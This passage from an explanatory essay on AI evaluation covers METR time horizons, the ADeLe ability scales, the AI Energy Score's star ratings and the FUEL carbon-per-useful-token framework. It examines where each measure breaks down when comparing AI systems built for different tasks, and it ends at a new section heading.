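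METR's human times for a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are based on guesses. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives the longest about 24 minutes. It then divided each question's time by the estimated chance that a contestant among roughly the top 250 in the country would get it right. METR put that chance at 10% for the last question, which turns 24 minutes into about four hours, longer than the whole exam. METR notes that its time estimates would be shorter if it had used the best contestants as its standard.

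Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, of 15, 60 and 240 minutes. A system with a horizon of 120 minutes should succeed on them 86%, 65% and 35% of the time, an average of 62%. So if a system scored 62%, METR would estimate its horizon at 120 minutes.

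This shortcut becomes unreliable when scores are high. A system that scores 90% on those three tasks gets a horizon of about 19 hours if the slope is 0.6, but about 7 hours if it is 1.2. Both horizons are far longer than the longest task. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Its slope is steep, so assuming 0.6 greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

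These were the results in 2025:

| Kind of task | Horizon of the best systems | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |

Part of the gap in computer use may come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

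Tesla's rate is about 0.6 doublings a year. METR calculated it by an entirely different method, and notes that mean time between failures is already a valid measure for driving. That measure may not be the same kind of quantity as a software horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A ten-hour drive takes one driver ten hours, but the last hour is usually no harder than the first.

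### Horizons in 2026

The software figures from 2025 are now far out of date. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show its limits. Barry recalculated its horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public and got 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

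METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days across models released since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

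That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

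### When task length doesn't predict failure

A time horizon is meaningful only if systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR checks this using each model's slope, which measures how steeply the odds of failure rise with task length. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, while with a slope of 0.25 it multiplies them by only 1.28. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models on it have slopes below 0.25.

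Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, fails this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this would not show that it can do 16 hours of human work. Video length is also a poor measure of human working time, because people can skip through a long video to find an answer.

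METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship. CG-Bench, another video test, records how much of each video one needs to see to answer the question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the test's 3,000 questions and found that doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, since the question stays about the same length. It also says measured human times might predict difficulty better than footage length does, so the failure may be partly due to using footage length as a substitute for human time.

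The time horizon measure fails in a different way on the science test GPQA Diamond. The time people need to answer a question seemed to predict failure well for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored low, but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored high. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its few remaining errors may come from faulty questions. The sample is small, so METR treats the pattern as noisy. Where longer tasks aren't harder for models, METR recommends reporting a plain percentage score, the system's speed, or how much more productive it makes people.

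The largest test of the unit outside software gives it little support. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge more than 60,000 answers from 41 language models on over 6,000 kinds of task from American jobs. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. The slope, about 0.08 per doubling of task length, is well below METR's cut-off. In roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically significant effect.

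Converting those results into horizons gives absurd numbers. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the answers, success falls to 50% at about 100 hours of human work, but reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person less than three seconds. Neither number would help an employer decide which tasks to give to an AI. Rough estimates of task times could explain some of the curve's flatness, because random error in the times weakens any relationship with success. But the same pattern appeared for large and small models, and for old and new ones.

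A steep drop in AI success rates as tasks get longer doesn't show that length makes tasks hard. The relationship is strong on LiveCodeBench, but METR suspects that the benchmark's hard problems are harder in other ways besides taking longer. Human working time can still indicate difficulty there, as long as the things that slow people down also make AI systems fail.

### Price as a unit

Money could be an alternative to time as a common unit, since people pay for taxi rides, transcripts and software alike, but only if price measures difficulty. Models should then fail more often on expensive jobs. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate wasn't significantly related to price. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those in other software tests where human time works well as a measure of difficulty. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still couldn't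 explain the result.

This result shows that a market price can fail as a measure of difficulty even within a single trade, where it has the best chance of working, but one model on one benchmark isn't much evidence against prices in general. METR suggests reporting the share of the available money that a system earns, or an unweighted average of its results. Earnings add up across jobs, but they measure what the completed work was worth to buyers, not how hard a job the system can do.

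METR has since used money to measure cost instead of difficulty. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that an "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a human yield the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

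Measuring in dollars lets METR add up wages, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI. The comparison works here because each 1% gain counts as the same improvement whoever makes it. Someone could also calculate separate expenditure horizons in dollars for driving and transcription. These would show the budget up to which AI is cheaper than people at each task, but they would change with wages and electricity prices even if no system improved.

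### Whether equal steps are equal

A system with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, and Lewis's doubts about the intervals on Epoch's scale also apply here. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results instead of assuming that each doubling of time adds the same difficulty.

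Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They see no reason to expect a steady relationship on longer tasks.

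Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published chart almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show general ability at software tasks, with minutes as convenient labels.

Nguyen and Fithian give five questions to ask before trusting a scale like this. Are the tasks representative of real ones? Do the results fit a model with a single number for ability and a single number for difficulty? Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and does it measure what we care about? Does human time predict failure? Do equal steps on the scale mean equal differences? They test only the last two and assume favourable answers to the rest. That is a reasonable way to narrow the problem for METR's software tasks, but a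 comparison of coding with driving depends heavily on whether human time means the same thing in both. They suspect that human time may not be the best measure for robots.

### What the gaps between domains mean

Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, while METR's first estimate of the model's software horizon was 122 minutes. The geometric mean of the two is about 16 minutes, which would be a poor estimate of the model's ability at either task. A general-purpose system's horizon therefore depends on the kind of task, and a single number is misleading unless it is reported with the tasks it covers.

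The gap is still informative, and percentage scores would not show it. A model might score 50% on both a test of office software and a mathematics contest. If the office tasks take people two minutes and the contest problems take two hours, the model can replace sixty times as much human work at one go in mathematics as in office software. Measuring in working time compares the two functions by a quantity that employers care about.

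Comparing time horizons doesn't show how well each system does its job. Transcribing a year of phone calls would take a person months, but under METR's rule about separable work it doesn't count as a long task, because many people could each transcribe a few sentences. Even a speech recogniser that never made a mistake would therefore get a short horizon, while a mediocre programming agent could get a much longer one because programming includes long tasks that nobody can split up.

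Growth rates are easier to compare across domains than the horizons themselves. The claim that software horizons doubled every few months while Tesla's took 20 months requires consistent timing within each domain, but a minute of driving needn't equal a minute of programming. The comparison still assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last, which Nguyen and Fithian found was not true between 2 and 30 minutes.

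Horizons can also differ between tidy tests and messy work in the same field. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does inside AI companies, and that the gap is growing. He mainly criticizes the extrapolations. METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length.

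TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's internal figures for October 2026. Agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. As a rough check, these figures imply a slope of about 0.46 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The slope is well above METR's cut-off, so human time seems to predict failure in this work. But the horizon is much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated in February for an older model from a rival company.

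Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, task lengths would have to differ 16-fold to produce a gap that large.

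## ADeLe: shared scales without a single score

Task length couldn't easily explain why OpenAI's agents did so much better at monitoring training runs than at writing software. The two kinds of work may also need different knowledge, or different amounts of logic and attention. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measure 18 sources of difficulty separately. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), gives each AI system an ability profile of 18 separate estimates, with no overall score.

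### Rating the questions

Eleven of the 18 demands are mental abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and "mind modelling" (working out what others believe or want). Five are areas of knowledge. Another is how unusual the question is. The last is volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, much like METR's measure. For each demand, a rubric describes levels from 0 (not needed) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B", "some B are C" and two similar statements may rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

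The researchers collected 16,108 questions, covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings for the 18 demands. To check these, five members of the team rated 900 questions, with three people on each, and then agreed on a final rating. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for ratings as scattered as random ones; researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The people averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.83. This is good evidence that the rubrics are clear, but weaker evidence that outsiders would apply them in the same way, since all five people belonged to the team.

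### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group questions by the level of that knowledge they demand, leaving out any question that rates higher on another demand. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Using 3,785 questions, they estimated an ability of 4.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

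This calculation uses only one model's answers, so testing another model can't change the result. Epoch's index and factor analysis infer their scales from a whole group of models, so their results can change when another is added. The ability estimate is also less sensitive than an average to the mix of questions. If someone added 500 copies of the 699 hardest natural science questions, Llama's accuracy would fall from 62% to below 40%. Its share of correct answers at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3.

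The profiles of the 15 language models in the study show patterns that an average would hide. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and quantitative reasoning. More surprisingly, they also did better at mind modelling, although only about 300 questions tested that.

The scores of the strongest models are less reliable. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few questions in the set are rated 5 or higher. The researchers therefore assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight when they fit the curve. Some models received ability scores above 5, which depend partly on this assumption. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so measuring them well would require harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels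 5 to 10+.

ADeLe's main contribution to comparing unlike systems is that its rubrics can link two tests directly, while Epoch's index can link them only through models that have taken both. Two systems that have never answered the same question could still be compared on logical reasoning, as long as the raters applied the rubric consistently to both sets of questions.

### Predicting success

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose four abilities are at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. This gap also explains the failure, and one could remedy it by improving the second ability or choosing a question that demands less of it.

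This prediction assumes that strength in the other abilities can't make up for the weak one. The supplement to the *Nature* article tests a formula that doesn't make this assumption. The formula applies the function σ, which Epoch and METR also use, to the gap between each ability and the matching demand.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
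| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| σ(ability − demand) | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The formula then combines the four percentages and a guessing term, which this example omits, using the same adjustable average as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The ordinary average is 67%, the geometric mean is 52% and the lowest value is 12%, so only the lowest value clearly predicts failure. Of the three settings Zhou and colleagues tried, the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones lies between the ordinary average and the geometric mean, and gives 57% here. The example therefore makes the prediction look more certain than the formula does.

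Data can help choose the setting because it is a factual question whether good logic makes up for missing knowledge when a model answers. By contrast, data couldn't settle Reynolds's rule about invented citations.

The researchers made the study's main predictions with random forests, programs that average many decision trees, rather than with this formula. They trained one for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of a correct answer to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

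| What the prediction uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The question's text, read by a retrained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The middle two rows come from the 2025 preprint, and the others come from the *Nature* supplement. The retrained Llama model predicts just as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The Llama model also loses more accuracy on new benchmarks, which are the best test of whether results are projectible in Reynolds's sense.

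The last row, the toughest comparison for ADeLe, uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty. On new benchmarks, that single rating achieves about four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing. Six of ADeLe's 19 ratings score 0.742 there, almost as high as the full set. So the case for having so many scales rests more on explaining failures than on predicting them.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The preprint gives a figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but this is an AUROC on familiar tasks. If the 88% comes from that figure, it isn't a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o was also the easiest model to predict. On new benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models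 largely to the shortage of very hard questions.

### What a job demands

The same scales describe every system and every job, and a job's demands show which abilities matter for it. Suppose system X has an ability of 4.5 in applied knowledge, which includes law, and 2.5 in quantitative reasoning, while system Y has 3 and 4. Reviewing contracts demands 4 and 1, and checking payroll demands 2 and 3. X is therefore the better choice for contracts and Y for payroll.

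Someone has to rate the job itself, because a benchmark's name can be misleading. A set of civil service exam questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also requires considerable use of most of the other abilities. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second test is much more demanding.

José Hernández-Orallo, one of ADeLe's developers, argued in 2017 that specialised and general systems need different kinds of evaluation, a distinction summarised in *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026). He considered task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a defined job, best for specialised systems. He recommended ability-oriented evaluation, which estimates more general capacities such as reasoning, for systems that people use in many contexts. Evaluators can test a speech recogniser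 on speech because its job is known, but no set of tests covers everything that people might ask of a large language model. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the model's abilities and use them to predict how it will perform on untested tasks.

Meertens and colleagues think this division is too simple, because many specialised systems work among people and other machines in changing conditions, and knowing their abilities helps to predict what they will do when something goes wrong. The objection is stronger for a delivery robot than for a speech recogniser, and it matters most before a system has a long record. Waymo's crash count covers 220 million miles and already reflects a wide range of traffic conditions, so an ability profile would have to add information that the count doesn't provide.

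### Whether level 4 means the same on every scale

Zhou and colleagues want levels to be comparable between scales, so they tie each level to the share of people who could answer a question at that level. A question is at level 3, for example, if 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would include someone who can answer it, which means that about three people in a thousand can. Each further level is meant to reduce that share tenfold.

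One of the preprint's illustrations doesn't fit this rule. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests that this may be level 4 for mind modelling, which would mean that about three people in 10,000 could answer it, but most five-year-olds can.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked the spacing with questions from school and reasoning tests that people had already taken. They asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international test solved a problem about walking speed. The models had to adjust that figure to account for people of other ages, people who never went to school and people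 who have forgotten the mathematics.

Each step up in level is meant to divide the share of people who succeed by 10. Romero and colleagues found that the actual factor was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up two levels would therefore make success about a thousand times rarer on the volume scale, but would reduce it by only about 40% on the spatial scale.

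These factors are rough because the language models' estimates are sometimes poor. Romero and colleagues tested the models by giving them the success rate on a question for a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asking for the whole group's rate. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that the whole group does as well as the subgroup. On a test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 from that assumption. For a set of countries that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real results. Still, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for factors ranging from 1.3 to 32 to be compatible with equal spacing.

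Romero and colleagues propose recalibrating the scales so that a given level is equally rare among people on every scale. That would support claims such as "this model's knowledge is rarer among people than its reasoning", but it wouldn't show that the model has more knowledge than reasoning. Epoch's domain indices have the same limit. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which describes a similar method for jobs, is more cautious. It treats level 4 in working memory and level 4 in understanding other minds as both high, without assuming that they are equivalent.

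Zhou and colleagues also describe each scale as a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice the demand of level 3. They write that doubling the demand halves the log odds of success, which are zero when the chance is 50% and negative below that. But on the curve they fit, the log odds fall by a fixed amount with each level and become negative once demand exceeds ability. If each doubling of demand halved the log odds, they would never reach zero, and a system with a better than even chance on easy questions would keep one however hard the questions became. The fitted curve supports an interval scale at most, and only if the logistic shape is right, an assumption that Lewis also questions in Epoch's index.

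Unequal spacing does little harm to ADeLe's predictions. A decision tree only tests whether a rating is above or below some value, so stretching a scale wouldn't affect it. Comparing a system's logic with a job's demand for logic also uses only one scale. Unequal spacing does harm comparisons between scales, which the study's radar charts encourage, and the averaging formula, which treats a one-level gap as equally serious everywhere.

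### Beyond text and human categories

ADeLe's ability scales come from a list that drew on human psychology and on research into animals and AI. The team left out hearing and vision because all the questions were text, and the scales don't fully cover navigation. The scales measure abilities, not tendencies such as risk aversion, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* treats separately. Microsoft thinks the method could extend to robots and to systems that handle images, but the published results cover only language models. A Waymo taxi has no ADeLe profile, and a speech recogniser couldn't answer its text questions.

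Categories that people understand may also miss what makes a question hard for a machine. Among questions where spatial reasoning was the highest-rated demand or tied for highest, models didn't fail more often as the spatial rating rose. Three ratings that don't describe mental abilities (how unusual, how long and how guessable a question is) were enough on their own to predict success or failure on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.742.

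Meertens and colleagues suggest how profiles might cover very different machines, such as a swarm of delivery robots, a gripper that handles crops and a network that classifies medical images. They want to compare the machines' awareness, which they define as the ability to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They make no claim about consciousness. Their provisional profile has five dimensions: awareness of space, of time, of the system's physical state, of its own processing and of the actions it can take.

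Meertens and colleagues would adapt the tasks to each machine, as biologists do when they test different species for the same ability. Evaluators would then score every machine on the same qualities, such as reliability and how well it copes with new conditions. This would remove the need for a common test but make it harder to know whether two tasks measure the same ability, which biologists still argue about for animals. Meertens and colleagues leave the tasks and metrics for others to specify, and their profiles of the three machines are hypothetical, so there is not yet evidence that such a comparison would work.

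### When neither profile is higher throughout

A company that needs one system for both contracts and payroll can't use the profiles of X and Y to choose between them, because each is ahead on one ability. This is Perrier's problem of systems that no single scale can rank, and ADeLe has no rule for resolving it. Such cases are likely to be common. For example, a large model that answers immediately may score higher on knowledge but lower on logic than a small model that reasons at length.

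The company could make its own rule by rating a sample of its real work, predicting each system's chance of success on every item and adding up the chances, much as a laboratory can weight MLPerf's times by its own workload. The total would be a single score that applied only to that company. Mistakes in contracts and payslips would count equally unless the company weighted them differently.

Even a system that scores higher on every scale isn't necessarily better for the job. Meertens and colleagues cite an experiment in which robot swarms moved boxes. The researchers varied how precisely the robots knew where the boxes were, and whether they could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient.

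## The AI Energy Score: efficiency relative to a task

The robot swarms could be ranked by efficiency because they all had the same job, moving boxes. Efficiency is useful output divided by input. The input to every AI system can be measured as electricity, in watt-hours (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). But the output depends on what the system is for, so a taxi's efficiency is measured in kilometres per watt-hour and a speech recogniser's in transcripts per watt-hour. These ratios can rank only systems that deliver the same service.

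Some efficiency figures can be compared across machines that do different jobs. A motor may turn 90% of its electricity into motion, and a boiler may turn 80% of its gas into heat. These percentages are comparable because input and output are both energy, so the units cancel. They don't cancel for an AI system that produces a transcript, because a transcript isn't an amount of energy. Measuring output in dollars per watt-hour would give different AI systems a common unit, but the results would change with market prices, as METR's expenditure horizons do. Chollet's learning efficiency has a similar structure, with skill as the output, and it also needs a stated range of tasks.

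Systems built for different purposes can often do the same task. A large language model and a small specialised program can both sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, and nothing in the argument rules out comparing them on that task. The AI Energy Score works roughly this way.

### Ten tasks on one kind of chip

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, launched the AI Energy Score with several partners. The company's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) covered 166 models. Its earlier proposal, *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models*, was inspired by the Energy Star programme for appliances, which the US government started in 1992.

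The project chose ten popular tasks. Five involve text: generating it, summarising it, classifying it, judging how similar two sentences are, and finding a question's answer in a passage. The others are classifying, captioning and generating images, detecting objects in images, and recognising speech. According to the AI Energy Score documentation, each task has 1,000 queries from three datasets. Every model runs through the queries ten times on Nvidia H100 chips, one query at a time, and its score is the average energy the chips use, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.

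The score leaves out the energy used by the main processor, memory and cooling. Commercial services also process many queries at once, which uses the chips more efficiently. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but not for predicting how much electricity a system will use in practice.

The current leaderboard dates from December 2025 and adds an eleventh task, reasoning. These are some of its results:

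| Task | Lowest (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage | 0.06 | 178.13 | 3,215 |
| Speech recognition | 0.62 | 86.68 | 140 |
| Text classification | 0.22 | 27.79 | 129 |
| Image generation | 186.81 | 1,639.85 | 9 |
| Image captioning | 45.75 | 179.93 | 4 |

The AI Energy Score leaderboard also displays the ratio between the highest and lowest energy use across all tasks, which is 342,822. The model that uses the most energy solves reasoning problems, and the one that uses the least extracts answers from passages. Most of the ratio probably reflects the difference between the two tasks, so it doesn't show that the first model wastes energy.

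The project also rates each model from one to five stars, comparing it only with other models on the same task. The most efficient image generator has five stars, even though it uses nearly seven times as much energy per query as the least efficient text classifier, which has one star.

The AI Energy Score further divides text generation models into three size classes. Class A models fit on a consumer graphics chip, class B models need one data-centre chip, and class C models need several. Llama 2 70B has five stars in class C despite using 1,649 Wh, while Microsoft's phi-4 has one star in class A at 29 Wh. Dividing models by size is harder to justify than dividing them by task, because someone who wants text written doesn't care how many chips the model occupies. The best defence is that larger models tend to write better, so size is a rough proxy for quality.

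Some substitute for quality is needed because the score does not measure how good the answers are. The documentation advises users to check accuracy separately. GPT-2, which would score zero on FrontierMath, has five stars for text generation.

### Which fifth gets five stars

The documentation describes the star bands in two incompatible ways. It first divides the range of energy use into five equal sections. It then gives five stars to the lowest 20% of models and one star to the highest 20%. Five invented models show how much this matters:

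| Energy used (Wh) | Stars if each band is a fifth of the energy range | Stars if each band is a fifth of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |

The range here is 100 Wh, so each energy band is 20 Wh wide and the first four models are all in the lowest one. If the 110 Wh model were removed, the bands would shrink to 1.2 Wh and the 16 Wh model would drop from five stars to one.

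The published ratings split the energy range, not the list of models, into five equal parts. On the February 2025 AI Energy Score leaderboard, text classifiers ranged from 0.22 to 27.79 Wh, which puts the top of the five-star band at about 5.7 Wh. Ten of the 13 models were below that, and all ten had five stars. If the rating had gone to the most efficient fifth of models, only two or three would have received it.

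One model that uses far more energy than the rest can therefore raise the other models' ratings. Among the small text generators tested in December 2025, IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny used 82 Wh and the next highest, Google's gemma-3-4b-pt, used 34 Wh. Gemma got four stars, but it would have got one without the IBM model in the group, because its energy use would then have been the highest.

The documentation says old ratings will be recalculated at every update, but the December leaderboard rated the new models only against one another and left the February ratings unchanged. As a result, phi-4 has one star at 28.74 Wh while gemma-3-4b-pt has four at 34.39 Wh, on the same task and in the same size class. If a company used the ratings in purchasing, as the documentation suggests, and required four stars, it would reject phi-4 and accept the model that uses more energy. The company would do better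 to set its limit in watt-hours.

Stars apply one rule to every task, as Geach's "the square of" applies one rule to every number, but this doesn't make them a common metric, because the same rating guarantees quite different levels of efficiency on different tasks. Five-star captioning models use at most about 6% more energy than the best one. Among models that find answers in passages, T5-base has five stars and uses roughly 600 times as much energy as the best.

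### The functional unit

Environmental researchers faced this problem long before AI. Life-cycle assessment is a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. It starts by defining a functional unit, the amount of service for which those effects are measured. *Towards Green AI* (Clemm, Wimalawarne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car, whose functional unit is typically one kilometre travelled. The assessor divides the emissions from building, driving and scrapping the car by the total kilometres it covers.

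The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a taxi uses 0.2 kWh per kilometre with one passenger and a bus uses 1.2 kWh with thirty. The taxi uses a sixth as much energy as the bus per vehicle-kilometre, but the bus uses only 0.04 kWh per passenger-kilometre, a fifth of the taxi's figure. Both calculations are correct, but the second is the useful one if the purpose is to move people.

For a language model, the AI Energy Score's unit is one answered query, regardless of the answer's quality. A stricter unit would set a minimum quality and a maximum response time.

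### FUEL: counting only the output that is good enough

Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, built a framework called FUEL around such a unit. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FUEL counts a token only if three conditions hold. The response it belongs to must reach a chosen quality score, the first token must appear within one second, and later tokens must take no more than 200 milliseconds each, about the speed at which people read. A separate AI model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives the quality scores. The researchers also fix how many requests arrive per second. Then

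carbon per functional unit = total emissions / number of tokens that qualify

The emissions in the numerator are the electricity used multiplied by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour, plus a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. They include emissions from tokens that fail.

A stricter quality requirement can change which model is more efficient. In a hypothetical example, a small model emits 10 grams of carbon dioxide while writing 1,000 tokens, and a large one emits 25 grams while writing the same number. If every token meets the requirement, the small model emits 10 milligrams per useful token and the large one 25. If a stricter requirement is met by only 200 of the small model's tokens and 800 of the large model's, the small model emits 50 milligrams per useful token and the large one about 31.

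Wu and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) on a news summarisation task. At one request per second and the loosest quality requirement, a score of −5, the smaller Qwen models emitted less. When the requirement was above 5, the smallest emitted the most, and at 15 it emitted over 1.8 times as much as the largest. With Llama, the larger model emitted over 20% less than the smaller one under the strict requirement.

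They also tested compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and two generations of hardware.

| Choice | Effect of a stricter quality requirement | Effect of more requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (Qwen) | Favours larger models | The 32B model becomes too slow above about 4 requests, then 14B or 7B is best |
| Compressing the stored weights to 4 bits | For the 14B model, turns a saving into a loss | The saving shrinks and can disappear |
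| Compressing weights and intermediate results to 8 bits | Still a saving over the uncompressed model | The saving holds |
| Older L40 chip or newer H100 | Little effect | L40 is better at low rates, H100 at high rates |

Tighter requirements change the ranking of model sizes and of one compression method but hardly affect the ranking of hardware, which depends mostly on the load. The older server does well at low rates partly because making it caused fewer emissions. Manufacturing its processor emitted about 10 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 43 kg for the newer server's.

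Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a single graphics chip, with models that are now old, so the exact crossover points won't carry over to current systems. The strict requirement also differed between model families, with a score of 15 for Qwen but 10 for Llama, because their scores had different ranges. The general result that matters here is that the greenest model size depended on what the output was for.

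FUEL still has a weakness because its unit counts tokens, while readers want a summary. Suppose two models each emit one gram while writing an acceptable summary, but one uses 100 tokens and the other 200. The wordier model is assigned half the emissions per functional unit for the same service. Counting acceptable summaries instead would fix this.

### Why OpenAI's and Google's figures don't compare

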